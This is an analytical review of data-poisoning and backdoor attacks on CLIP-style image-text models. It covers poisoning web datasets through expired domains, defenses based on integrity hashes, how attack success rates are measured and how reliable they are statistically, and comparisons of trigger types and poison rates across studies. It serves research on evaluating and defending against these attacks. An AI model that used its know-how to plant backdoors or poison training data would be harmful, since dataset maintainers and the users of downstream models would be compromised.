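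This is strong evidence that targeted poisoning can work on datasets of hundreds of millions of pairs, and that the attacker doesn't need to write the captions. The success rates are imprecise, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the classes tested had plenty of suitable captions. Because the experiment used only one poison count and one model, we can't tell whether success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset.

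Carlini and colleagues did not test a trigger, so their result doesn't extend to backdoors. They also did not poison a live dataset. The domains they bought returned an error instead of an image, and no one outside the project trained on the swapped images.

To check whether anyone had already carried out the attack, they also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in CC3M, where a domain speculator was returning advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the millions of domains with changed images. The search used data from 2022, before their paper publicized the method.

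### What integrity hashes prevent, and what they cost

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. If the makers of a dataset publish the hash of every image, the download program can hash each file it receives and discard any that don't match. An attacker who later buys a domain that hosts some of the images can't produce a different picture with the right hash, so the program will discard any replacement.

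Hashes don't protect against pairs that were poisoned before the dataset's makers computed the hashes. If an attacker posts a patched photo of a dog with a banana caption before the crawl, the photo gets a valid hash. According to Carlini and colleagues, the original image files of LAION-400M no longer exist, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. Any image that someone had swapped before that download would also pass the hash check.

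The main drawback of checking hashes is lost data. Websites recompress their pictures, resize them or upload sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash, just as an attack would. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded it again in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Strict checking would have thrown away 62% of the images still available, almost all of them presumably harmless.

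The loss can come quickly. A picture whose CLIP embedding has changed is normally no longer the same file, so hashes taken at LAION-400M's release would have rejected most of the 183 million changed images, or up to 45% of the dataset, within nine months. (Some of the differences may come from how the two copies were processed.)

A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when an image is resized or compressed, so using one to check images would keep more of the data. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues expect them to be of little use against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's.

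### What the maintainers did

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study. Six now come with SHA-256 hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to *img2dataset*, the program that sent about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

LAION (2024), the nonprofit that publishes the LAION datasets, says it created hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 in response to the study. It later compared the hashes with lists of known child sexual abuse images, removed the matching links, and released the resulting dataset of 5.5 billion image-text pairs as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024.

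Some new datasets had hashes from the start. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a collection of image links and captions, and lists a SHA-256 hash for each image as a "Safeguard for data poisoning." But Carlini and colleagues name three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper and still had no hashes.

Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. They also said that hashes alone might not change much, because LAION-400M's maintainers had made checking them optional for the many users who would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

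Hash checking was still optional in late 2026. *img2dataset* leaves it off by default, and its documentation recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe" but warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Experience with two older face datasets suggests that few people will turn it on. Both came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

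The other solution is to store the images centrally. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this for public-domain pictures. Copyright prevents this for most web images, and lists of links remain common. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that anyone who wants CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs has to scrape the web for them.

*Theia* (2026) had to do the same for Incidents1M, a collection of labeled images, many of whose links had died. Its download program rejects incomplete files and error pages saved as images, and replaces each dead link with another from the list. Those checks only confirm that a file is a valid image, so a picture from a domain's new owner would pass them.

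## How should zero-shot attack success be measured?

Getting poisoned pairs into a dataset doesn't guarantee that a model trained on it will misbehave. Researchers measure whether it does with the attack success rate (ASR). For a backdoor in a zero-shot classifier, the calculation is

$$
\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x\oplus \mathrm{trigger})=t\right]
$$

where D is a set of test images, x ⊕ trigger is an image with the trigger added, ŷ is the class the model picks, and t is the attacker's target class. Each image adds 1 to the sum if the model picks the target and 0 if it picks anything else. The formula leaves a lot open: which images are in D, which classes the model can choose from, how the prompts word them, which class is the target and where the trigger goes. It also applies to a single trained model, and a second model trained on the same data may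 behave differently.

### Which images, labels and prompts

Bansal and colleagues leave images of the target class out of D. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* defines ASR as the percentage of "banana" predictions when the patch is present, and does not mention excluding these images. On ImageNet, the exclusion changes ASR by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Including images of the target class can noticeably inflate the attack success rate (ASR) on a dataset with few classes. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) tested several backdoored CLIP models on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, mostly with airplane as the target. They measured an ASR of about 9.9% even when the image and text encoders were both clean. A model that classified every CIFAR-10 image correctly would label exactly 10% of them as airplanes, so they probably included the airplane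 images. If those images are included, a backdoor that works on half of the other images gets an ASR of 55%.

The list of candidate labels also affects the measured success rate. A random guess hits the target 0.1% of the time among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but 10% of the time among ten. Which labels are on the list matters too, because a triggered image only has to be closer to the target's sentence than to the other labels' sentences. ImageNet includes lemons and pineapples as well as bananas. If banana were the target and the only fruit on the list, an image whose embedding was close to fruits in general would count as a success.

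Sometimes the target isn't among the candidate labels, because people reuse CLIP on datasets that have no banana class. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, handles a similar problem by adding the target class to the test labels. *BadCLIP++* (2026), an attack paper, uses substitute measures for linear probes. If the dataset has a broader class related to the target, the paper reports "ASR-Proxy". Otherwise it reports "Dominant ASR", the share of triggered images that receive the most common prediction. With ten classes, that share is always at least 10%, even if nobody attacked the model. Dominant ASR shows that the trigger pushes images toward one class, but not that the attacker chose that class, so it doesn't belong in the same table column as ordinary ASR.

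The wording of the test prompts can favor the attacker. Bansal and colleagues gave their poisoned images captions such as "a photo of a banana" and tested the model with sentences of the same form, so the model may have trained on the exact prompt that determines whether the attack succeeds. Carlini and Terzis took their backdoor captions from the training data, so their attacker didn't need to know the test prompts. Testing a backdoored model with prompts that don't appear among the poisoned captions would show how much the attack depends on this overlap.

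### Which target, and where the trigger goes

Like several earlier studies, *BadCLIP++* uses banana as the target. A shared target makes studies easier to compare, but an ASR of 99% for banana is a result for only one class. Banana may also be an unusually convenient choice. CC3M has at least 1,500 captions that mention bananas, whereas *ToxicTextCLIP* reports that in a collection of about a million captions, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30. An attacker targeting one of those classes would have to write new captions or repeat existing ones.

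Carlini and Terzis chose the target class at random for their targeted attacks, and Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman did so for both kinds of attack. Random targets give a better estimate of how well an attack works on a typical class if there are enough of them. A single random target has the same weakness as a fixed one and makes the results harder to compare with those of other studies.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested with the patch in the same corner as in training, as did Carlini and Terzis in their main backdoor experiment. When Carlini and Terzis moved the patch at test time, a model trained on corner patches responded to it less. Testing in the trained position is fair if the attacker edits image files and so decides where the patch goes. It is less informative about a printed sticker in a photographed scene, because the sticker could appear anywhere in the frame.

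CLIP's usual preprocessing resizes an image and keeps the central square, which can cut off a patch in the corner. A study that adds the patch after this step will measure a higher ASR than an attacker could get by uploading a patched image, unless the attacker allows for the crop.

### What an unpoisoned model scores

Attack success rate (ASR) counts every prediction of the target class, including those a clean model would also make. Researchers can count these by running the same triggered images through a model trained without the poison.

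Bansal and colleagues measured this baseline in 2023 on OpenAI's released CLIP model and got 0%. After they fine-tuned the model on poisoned data, the ASR was 94.6%, so the poison must have caused the increase. But the baseline can be much higher than zero. As described earlier, Huang and colleagues recovered near-perfect triggers from models nobody had deliberately attacked. An attacker who optimizes a trigger against a public CLIP model may also produce a pattern that fools clean models. Without a baseline, that would look like a successful backdoor even if the poisoned pairs had no effect.

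For targeted poisoning, the equivalent check is whether a clean model already assigns the chosen image to the attacker's class. This is unlikely with a random image and 1,000 classes, but more likely if the attacker picks an image and a class that are easily confused, such as a photo of a dog and the class "cat".

### One model is one trial

With 49,950 test images, the sampling error of an ASR near 99% is less than 0.1 percentage points. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested their backdoors on 300 images, so the 78% they measured in 2023 for an undefended model has a margin of about 5 points. Both margins reflect only the choice of test images, not how the ASR would vary if the model were retrained with different starting weights and a different batch order. An attacker on the web can't choose either, so the attack should be judged by how often it works across training runs, with each trained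 model counted as one replicate.

Some experiments suggest that retraining changes ASR little. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained supervised CIFAR-10 classifiers with five random seeds, and ASR varied by less than half a percentage point for three of the four attacks tested. Xiang and colleagues used three seeds for some of their attacks on CLIP and found even less variation, with standard deviations of at most 0.02 points for image triggers. However, the supervised classifiers were trained at a poison rate of 5%. The CLIP models all started from the same pretrained weights, and their ASRs were so close to 100% that they could hardly vary.

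Attacks that barely work are less predictable. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis backdoored small models with 5 million parameters and measured the effect with the z-score explained below. Some models scored 5.4, about as high as their full-size models, and others only 0.3, so the same attack could succeed or fail almost completely. This variation makes their average ASR of about 50% with 300 poisoned pairs hard to interpret. Every model may have misclassified about half of the patched images, or half of the models may have misclassified nearly all of them. Individual results for the 32 models would distinguish these cases.

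Targeted poisoning is cheaper to replicate, because one model can contain several attacks. Carlini and Terzis needed only 32 models in total for it, compared with 32 per poison rate for backdoors. (Huang and colleagues later put three triggers with different targets in a single model, so one backdoor per model isn't a strict limit.)

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, who developed the pretraining defense RoCLIP, saved more computation by attacking 16 images in one model. Each image had 50 poisoned pairs, or 800 in total, in a training set of 1 million. They reported a success rate of 93.75% (15 of 16 images) without a defense and 12.5% (two of 16) with RoCLIP. In some other tests with RoCLIP, the rate was 0%.

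Zero successes in 16 attempts leaves room for a fairly high true rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all 16 fail is (1 − p)¹⁶. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper end is the value of p for which

$$
(1-p)^{16}=0.025,\qquad p=1-0.025^{1/16}\approx 0.206
$$

A defense that lets through one attack in five would still produce a perfect score about 3% of the time. The table applies the same exact method to several results.

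| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, no defense | 15 of 16 | 70% to 99.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, RoCLIP | 2 of 16 | 2% to 38% |
| No successes among 16 images | 0 of 16 | 0% to 21% |
| No successes among 32 images | 0 of 32 | 0% to 11% |
| *ToxicTextCLIP*, no defense | 23 of 24 | 79% to 99.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, targeted attack on ResNet-50 | 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |

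The last row is my reading of a reported ASR of 100%: Huang and colleagues describe choosing one random image.

These intervals assume that the attempts are independent, but all 16 images share one model. If that training run happened to be hard to poison, all 16 attacks would tend to fail. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, the 16 images would carry as much information as four independent ones, and the upper limit after zero successes would rise from 21% to 60%. Estimating ρ requires more than one model. The ten targeted attacks that Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues ran in one LAION-400M model have the same limitation.

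A test on 16 images can still detect a large effect, since a drop from 15 successes to two is very unlikely to be luck in the choice of images. But the test is too small to establish that a defense reduces the risk to nearly zero.

Reporting counts alongside percentages also makes errors easier to find. *ToxicTextCLIP* attacked 24 images, yet one of its results under a defense is 64.17%, which would be 15.4 images. That is either a misprint or an average over several runs. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman report a backdoor ASR of 37.5% in one table and 42.3% in another for what appears to be the same undefended model. On 300 test images, 37.5% would be 112.5 images.

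### What another model costs

Researchers train few models because each one takes a lot of compute. Carlini and Terzis (2021) needed about 100 GPU-hours per model on CC3M and 600 on YFCC. They calculate the compute for their main backdoor experiment as 3 × 32 × 12 ≈ 10,000 GPU-hours, for three poison rates, 32 models per rate and presumably 12 hours per model. The product is only 1,152, but they trained on eight GPUs at once, and multiplying by eight gives 9,216.

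These experiments still take a lot of compute on newer hardware. In 2025, Huang and colleagues estimated that each attack took about 100 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs for CC3M and 400 for CC12M. They allotted 1,800 GPU-hours to test nine types of attack on two image encoders, which is enough to train one model per combination. Their full set of experiments took an estimated 6,700 GPU-hours.

The table shows how much the intervals would narrow with more models. It assumes, for illustration, that the ASRs of separately trained models have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible only for an attack that sometimes fails. The intervals are rough because ASR must lie between 0% and 100%.

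| Models | GPU-hours on CC3M | GPU-hours on YFCC | 95% interval around the mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 600 | no estimate possible |
| 3 | 300 | 1,800 | ± 75 points |
| 8 | 800 | 4,800 | ± 25 points |
| 32 | 3,200 | 19,200 | ± 11 points |

Three models are enough to confirm that an attack works nearly every time, but not to estimate the success rate of an unreliable one. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman say they put 16 targets in one model because of the 3,200 GPU-hours. They also trained on 1 million pairs instead of 3 million, and on 100,000 for their smaller tests.

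### The backdoor z-score

Carlini and Terzis looked for a measure that varies less from model to model, so that eight models per setting would be enough. Their backdoor z-score compares how similar triggered images are to one another with how similar ordinary images are:

$$
z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\langle f(u\oplus bd),f(v\oplus bd)\rangle-\operatorname{mean}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{SD}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}
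$$

Here f is the image encoder, u and v are two test images, and bd is the backdoor trigger. The numerator is the rise in average similarity when both images carry the trigger. The denominator is the standard deviation of the similarities between ordinary images.

The formula printed in their paper divides by the variance instead, which doesn't fit their own numbers. They report a similarity of 0.78 for triggered pairs and 0.1 for ordinary ones, and describe this difference of 0.68 as five standard deviations. One standard deviation is therefore 0.136, and the variance is about 0.0185. Dividing 0.68 by the variance would give a score of about 37, but the scores they report for working backdoors are between about 2.5 and 6, so they almost certainly divided by the standard deviation. Anyone who implements the printed formula will get scores that can't be compared with theirs.

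Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so z in that model can't exceed (1 − 0.1) / 0.136, or about 6.6. A z of 2.5 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.44, and a z of 5.9 to 0.90.

Carlini and Terzis wrote that the z-score "directly measures attack success rate", because the more similar two images are, the more likely the model is to give them the same label. But that label may not be the attacker's. If the trigger moved every image to one spot near "a photo of a truck", the z-score would be high and the ASR for banana would be zero. A large patch could also raise a clean model's z-score, because all the patched images share some pixels. The z-score works well for comparing versions of one attack, but only after an ASR measurement has confirmed that the attack reaches its target.

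### Why a linear probe can give a different answer

The poisoned pairs pull the embeddings of triggered images toward that of the banana sentence, but a linear probe classifies images using weights learned from labeled photos. The triggered images that Bansal and colleagues measured had embeddings far from those of real banana photos, so the attack does not guarantee that a probe will classify them as bananas.

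Suppose a triggered image has a similarity of 0.4 to the banana sentence and at most 0.2 to any other. Zero-shot classification labels it a banana. Suppose also that the probe's weights for each class point toward the average photo of that class, and that the triggered image has a similarity of 0.15 to the average banana photo but 0.3 to the average crossword puzzle, which a checkerboard patch resembles. The probe labels it a crossword puzzle. If this happened for every triggered image, the same encoder would have an ASR of 100% under zero-shot classification and zero under the probe.

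The gap between attack success under zero-shot classification and under a probe varies across studies. In 2021, some of Carlini and Terzis's backdoors fooled zero-shot classification but not a probe. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.94% under zero-shot classification and 89.81% under a probe trained on clean ImageNet images. In 2026, Xiang and colleagues reproduced a Carlini-and-Terzis-style attack by fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP, and measured an ASR of essentially 100% with both zero-shot classification and a classifier trained on frozen image features.

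Xiang and colleagues also swapped encoders between clean and poisoned models. With the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, the success rate stayed at 99.99%. With the clean image encoder and the poisoned text encoder, it fell to the 9.9% baseline. In this fine-tuned model, the backdoor was therefore in the image encoder, where a linear probe can pick it up. The swap test needs no further training, and it would be useful to repeat it on models poisoned from scratch.

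A low ASR under a probe is weak evidence that an encoder is safe, because others may use the same encoder with text prompts or train a probe on different labels.

### What retrieval measures add

Many people use CLIP for search rather than classification. They type a query, and the system ranks a pool of images by similarity. An attacker may then only need a chosen image to appear near the top. Hit@k measures how often that happens. For query i, let r_i be the best rank that any of the attacker's target items reaches. Over N queries,

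$$
\mathrm{Hit@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[r_i\le k],\qquad \mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}
$$

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit for lower positions. If the best ranks for three queries are 1, 3 and 12, Hit@1 is 33%, Hit@5 and Hit@10 are both 67%, and MRR is 0.47.

*ToxicTextCLIP* describes Hit@k differently, as the proportion of target images ranked in the top k. Under that definition, Hit@1 could not exceed 4% with 25 test images in the target class, because only one image can rank first. The paper reports a Hit@1 of up to 98.68%, so it must count queries, as in the formula above.

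Hit@k also depends heavily on the pool. A hit is less likely in a larger pool and more likely when the pool contains more target images. One of the tests by Xiang and colleagues reranks ten candidates, so Hit@10 would be 100% for any model. The baseline, which is the rate without an attack, also rises with k. *ToxicTextCLIP* reports baselines of 0.38% for Hit@1 and 5.84% for Hit@10. It gives the same baselines for models trained on CC3M and on YFCC, even though their clean accuracies are 33.43% and 11.01%. Baselines for two models that different are unlikely to match to two decimal places, so one set may be a copy of the other.

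Retrieval can also expose differences that classification hides, but the test has to include triggered images or queries. Xiang and colleagues found that three backdoors with success rates near 100% in classification scored only 0.01% in image-text retrieval, which they take as evidence that success on one task doesn't carry over to another. However, zero-shot classification and retrieval rank the same image-text similarities, so a patched image that lies closest to the banana sentence should also rank high in a search for bananas, if it is in the pool. The near-zero score may therefore reflect the contents of the pool or the definition of a hit more than any weakness in the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* tests retrieval more directly by submitting triggered queries and measuring the attack's success in the top one and top ten results.

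### Reading ASR beside two accuracies

A model that had learned nothing would have an ASR close to zero, and clean accuracy distinguishes it from a model that resisted the attack. In 2025, Huang and colleagues tested a trigger called BLTO on two image encoders at a poison rate of 0.1%. The ASR was 98.3% with a ResNet-50 and 13.2% with a ViT-B/16, a type of Transformer. However, the ViT-B/16's clean accuracy was only 6.4%, compared with 15.2% to 15.7% under every other attack on that encoder. The training run probably went wrong, in which case the low ASR is weak evidence that the encoder resists BLTO.

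Defenses can produce the same pattern. One fine-tuning method that Bansal and colleagues tried in 2023 brought the ASR of a patch attack below 1%, but also cut clean accuracy from 19% to 13%.

A study needs to report triggered accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly, as well as clean accuracy and ASR. The model can assign a triggered image to the attacker's class, its correct class or another wrong class. ASR counts only the first outcome, and clean accuracy doesn't separate the other two because it is measured on images without the trigger. For example, two defended models could both have a clean accuracy of 60% and an ASR of 1%, but have triggered accuracies of 58% and 5%. The trigger would be almost harmless against the first model. Against the second, the attacker could no longer choose the label but could still cause most images to be misclassified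 by adding the trigger.

Triggered accuracy should be compared with the model's own clean accuracy, not with 100%. Models trained on CC3M misclassify about four in five ordinary ImageNet photos, so a high error rate on triggered images is not enough to show that an attack worked. A clean model's triggered accuracy is also a useful baseline, because a patch or a blended picture can hide part of the object and cause some errors without any backdoor.

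### What a study should report

Differences in evaluation can change conclusions about defenses as well as attacks. Abad and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers, and found that the effectiveness of a defense varied substantially with the evaluation setup. For CLIP-style models, a reader needs at least the following to interpret an ASR:

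- the poison count, the poison rate, the number of epochs, and whether the poison was present in pretraining or fine-tuning
- the target classes, how the researchers chose them, and whether the caption set overlaps with the test prompts
- the test images, the full label set, the prompts, and whether target-class images count
- the trigger's size and position in training and at test time, and whether cropping comes before or after it
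- the ASR of a clean model on the same triggered images
- the number of separately trained models, the result for each, and the counts behind every percentage
- clean accuracy and triggered accuracy
- for linear probes, the labeled training data, and for retrieval, the size of the pool and the number of target items in it

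## Which attacks work at low poison rates, and can published results be compared?

Patch triggers work at the lowest poison rates, 0.01% of the training set or less. Most other triggers have succeeded at around 0.1% in at least one study. But reported success rates for the same attack differ so much between papers that a ranking compiled from several of them would mostly reflect how each team trained and tested its models.

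### The standard triggers

Most of these triggers come from earlier work on supervised image classifiers:

- A patch is a small square pasted onto the image. Huang and colleagues use a black-and-white checkerboard, Bansal and colleagues use random noise, and Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman enlarge a 4 by 4 grid of random colors.
- Blended lays a faint second picture over the whole image. For Huang and colleagues this is a picture of Hello Kitty, and for Bansal and colleagues it is noise.
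- WaNet bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, and adds no pattern of its own.
- SIG adds a faint pattern that repeats across the image, such as stripes.
- The Nashville filter changes the colors in the style of an Instagram filter.
- BLTO, short for bi-level trigger optimization, uses a trigger that the attacker has optimized in advance to work against contrastive training.
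- A clean-label attack usually uses a patch, but only on images whose captions already name the target class.
- A multi-trigger attack plants several triggers in one dataset. Huang and colleagues combine the patch, the Nashville filter and WaNet, and aim them either at one class or at a different class each.

All of these change the image, whereas *ToxicTextCLIP* puts its trigger in the text.

### Ten attacks in one study

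Huang and colleagues trained poisoned models to test a detection method, and their results are the broadest comparison of attacks on models trained from scratch. They used the 2.3 million CC3M pairs they could download, so a poison rate of 0.01% is about 230 pairs and 0.1% is about 2,300. The table gives ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attack | Poison rate | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
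| Patch | 0.01% (ViT: 0.1%) | 100.0% (17.0%) | 99.8% (15.2%) |
| Clean-label patch | 0.07% | 95.0% (17.1%) | 19.0% (15.7%) |
| Nashville filter | 0.1% | 78.7% (16.7%) | 41.4% (15.7%) |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8% (16.2%) | 12.2% (15.2%) |
| Blended | 0.1% | 75.9% (16.8%) | 95.8% (15.7%) |
| SIG | 0.1% | 67.3% (16.3%) | 82.9% (15.3%) |
| BLTO | 0.1% | 98.3% (16.7%) | 13.2% (6.4%) |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 79.5% (16.5%) | 28.5% (15.3%) |
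| Three triggers, three targets | 0.1% | 74.7% (16.2%) | 36.2% (15.2%) |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.01% | 100.0% (16.8%) | 100.0% (15.5%) |

The poison rates differ because Huang and colleagues wanted every attack to work. They used Carlini and Terzis's rate of 0.01% for the patch and for targeted poisoning, and ran a coarse search for the lowest rate at which each of the other attacks often succeeded. The ASRs therefore don't compare the attacks at the same poison rate. On the ResNet-50, the patch had a higher ASR than WaNet with a tenth of the poisoned pairs, which is good evidence that the patch is the stronger attack. But the table doesn't show what ASR WaNet would have reached at 0.01%.

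The clean-label rate of 0.07% is odd because the search was coarse and every other attack ended up at 0.1%. The rate corresponds to about 1,600 pairs, and CC3M has at least 1,500 captions that mention bananas, so Huang and colleagues may have used every banana caption available. If so, a clean-label attacker who only alters existing pairs can't raise the poison rate further without choosing a more common target.

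On the ViT-B/16, six of the eight backdoor attacks that used the same poison rate on both encoders were weaker, and two were stronger. WaNet fell from 83.8% to 12.2%, while Blended rose from 75.9% to 95.8%. BLTO's fall means little, since its low clean accuracy suggests a failed training run. The patch still worked, but at ten times the poison rate.

One possible explanation is that a Transformer trained on so few pairs doesn't learn to recognize alterations to what is already in the image. WaNet and the Nashville filter only make such alterations, whereas Blended and SIG add a pattern. Nobody has tested this explanation. The search for minimum poison rates seems to have been done on the ResNet-50, since 12.2% is not a high success rate. A higher poison rate might have made WaNet work on the ViT-B/16 too, so the table doesn't establish that Transformers resist it.

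Results also change with the training data. Huang and colleagues repeated most of the attacks on CC12M and on RedCaps, a collection of captioned images from Reddit, with the ResNet-50 and the same poison rates. WaNet reached 92.3% on CC12M but only 35.8% on RedCaps, while SIG reached 61.7% and 97.9%. The patch stayed above 96% and the clean-label attack above 91% on all three datasets. The patch's advantage is therefore fairly well supported for this encoder, but the order of WaNet, SIG, Blended and the Nashville filter isn't well supported.

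*BadCLIP++* compares its own attack with 12 others, which makes it the larger study by number of attacks, but some of those attacks corrupt the encoder directly. An attacker who can only plant image-text pairs on the web can't do that.

### The same patch in four studies

Four groups have measured undefended patch attacks on models with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CC3M or part of it.

| Study | Poison count | Training pairs | Poison rate | Exposures | ASR |
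|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 9,000 | about 50% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 4,800 | 95.26% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 19,200 | 98.1% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 96,000 | 99.94% |
| Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman | 150 | 1 million | 0.015% | 3,600 | 78% |
| Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman | 150 | 100,000 | 0.15% | 4,500 | 49% |
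| Huang and colleagues | 230 | 2.3 million | 0.01% | 6,900 | 100% |

The figures from Carlini and Terzis date from 2021, those from Bansal and colleagues and from Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman from 2023, and the last from 2025.

Across these results, attack success does not rise consistently with any of the three measures of dose. Bansal and colleagues reached 95% success with a quarter as many poisoned pairs as Carlini and Terzis used to reach about 50%. In Bansal and colleagues' own experiments, cutting the number of poisoned pairs from 1,500 to 75 lowered success by less than five percentage points. Something other than the amount of poison must explain most of the gap between the papers.

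The studies differ in many ways at once:

| Study | Captions on poisoned images | Target class | Batch size | Epochs | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | found in the training data | probably random | 1,024 | up to 30 | 88,000 |
| Bansal and colleagues | templates | banana | 128 | 64 | 1.5 million |
| Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (1 million pairs) | training captions or templates | random | 512 | 24 | 47,000 |
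| Huang and colleagues | templates | banana | 1,024 | 30 | 67,000 |

The studies also differ in their optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the model. Carlini and Terzis trained with momentum SGD at a learning rate of 0.0002. Bansal and colleagues used AdamW at 0.0005, and Huang and colleagues used AdamW at 0.001.

The most puzzling gap is between the results of Carlini and Terzis and those of Huang and colleagues, because their setups are so similar. Both used the same checkerboard size, batch size and number of epochs. Huang and colleagues write that they reproduced the earlier results except for clean accuracy, yet their ASR is twice as high, with fewer poisoned pairs.

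Chance might explain Huang and colleagues' result taken alone. If Carlini and Terzis's average of 50% came from 32 models, half of which failed completely, a single new model would have an even chance of looking perfect. But the three models from Bansal and colleagues also scored above 95%. Under the same assumption, four successes in a row would happen only one time in 16, so chance is a poor explanation for all four.

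### Which differences have been tested?

Patch position is unlikely to explain why one paper reports 50% and the other 98% at 300 pairs, because Carlini and Terzis compared fixed and random patches at that count and found them about equally effective.

Data augmentation, which randomly crops, recolors or rewords the training examples, can greatly reduce ASR. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman found in 2023 that adding strong image and text augmentation to ordinary CLIP training cut the ASR of a patch from 42.3% to 0.33%, in a test with 90 poisoned pairs among 100,000. Random cropping alone can remove a patch that sits in a corner. Differences in each group's default augmentation could therefore matter a great deal, but nobody has checked whether they explain the gaps in the table.

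Indirect evidence also suggests that longer training helps the attacker. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman planted 150 poisoned pairs in a set of 1 million and in a set of 100,000. The attack success rate was 78% in the larger set but only 49% in the smaller one, even though the smaller set's poison rate was ten times higher. If the smaller run used the same schedule as their other tests of that size, it had only about 12,000 training steps, compared with 47,000 for the larger run. They write that they stopped the larger run after 24 epochs partly because more training makes a model easier to poison. Neither observation isolates the effect of training length, because the batch size also changed and the target class was random.

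Carlini and Terzis tested only targeted poisoning when they compared template captions with captions from the training data, so it is unknown how the choice of captions affects backdoors.

The roles of the optimizer and batch size are conjecture. AdamW scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so parameters that only rare examples affect can still change quickly. This would favor a rare trigger and is consistent with the table, where both groups known to have used AdamW got ASRs above 95%. But both groups also used templates and banana. Retraining Carlini and Terzis's setup with one of these choices changed at a time would separate the explanations.

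### One name, several triggers

Comparing other attacks across papers is even harder, because papers can use the same name for attacks with different triggers. The table shows the poison count, the poison rate and the attack success rate (ASR) without a defense.

| Attack | Bansal and colleagues (3 million pairs) | Huang and colleagues (2.3 million) | Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
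| Blended | 1,500, 0.05%: 99.45% | 2,300, 0.1%: 75.9% | 90, 0.09%: 28.0% |
| WaNet | 1,500, 0.05%: 99.17% | 2,300, 0.1%: 83.8% | 256, 0.256%: 43.4% |
| Clean-label | 1,500, 0.05%: 83.58% | 1,610, 0.07%: 95.0% | 512, 0.512%: 97.3% |

The clean-label attack is the weakest of the three in Bansal and colleagues' study and the strongest in the other two. Taken alone, Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker loses about 16 points by keeping the true captions. The other two studies suggest no loss, although neither gave all three attacks the same dose.

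The trigger itself is a likely reason for the difference for Blended. Noise over the whole image may be easier or harder for the model to learn than a transparent cartoon cat. A paper that reports a result for "Blended" therefore needs to specify which pattern it blended and how strongly.

### What expired links do to a comparison

Even two groups that follow the same protocol on CC3M won't train on the same data, because links expire. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues had found 2.9 million images still online in 2023, whereas Huang and colleagues obtained 2.3 million pairs. The size of a copy therefore depends on when, and perhaps how, a group downloads it.

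At a fixed poison rate of 0.01%, using a smaller copy of the dataset cuts the number of poisoned samples from 332 to 230. It also lowers clean accuracy, and Huang and colleagues give the smaller copy as the reason their models fall short of OpenCLIP's published figures. For a clean-label attack, a smaller copy also reduces the number of captions that name the target.

Some dead links still return an image. Huang and colleagues found that some images in their copy were only notices that the original was no longer available, still paired with the original captions. The download program counts these pairs as successful downloads, so even the number of pairs obtained overstates how much usable data a group has.

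Huang and colleagues expect that missing links will not affect the ASR. This is plausible for an attack that succeeds nearly every time, because losing a few hundred thousand clean pairs should make little difference to it, but it is a less safe assumption for an attack that succeeds only half the time.

### Why fine-tuning results need a separate ranking

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's released CLIP for five epochs on data containing 1,500 poisoned pairs and reached an attack success rate of 94.6%. The same number of poisoned pairs had given 99.94% in pretraining.

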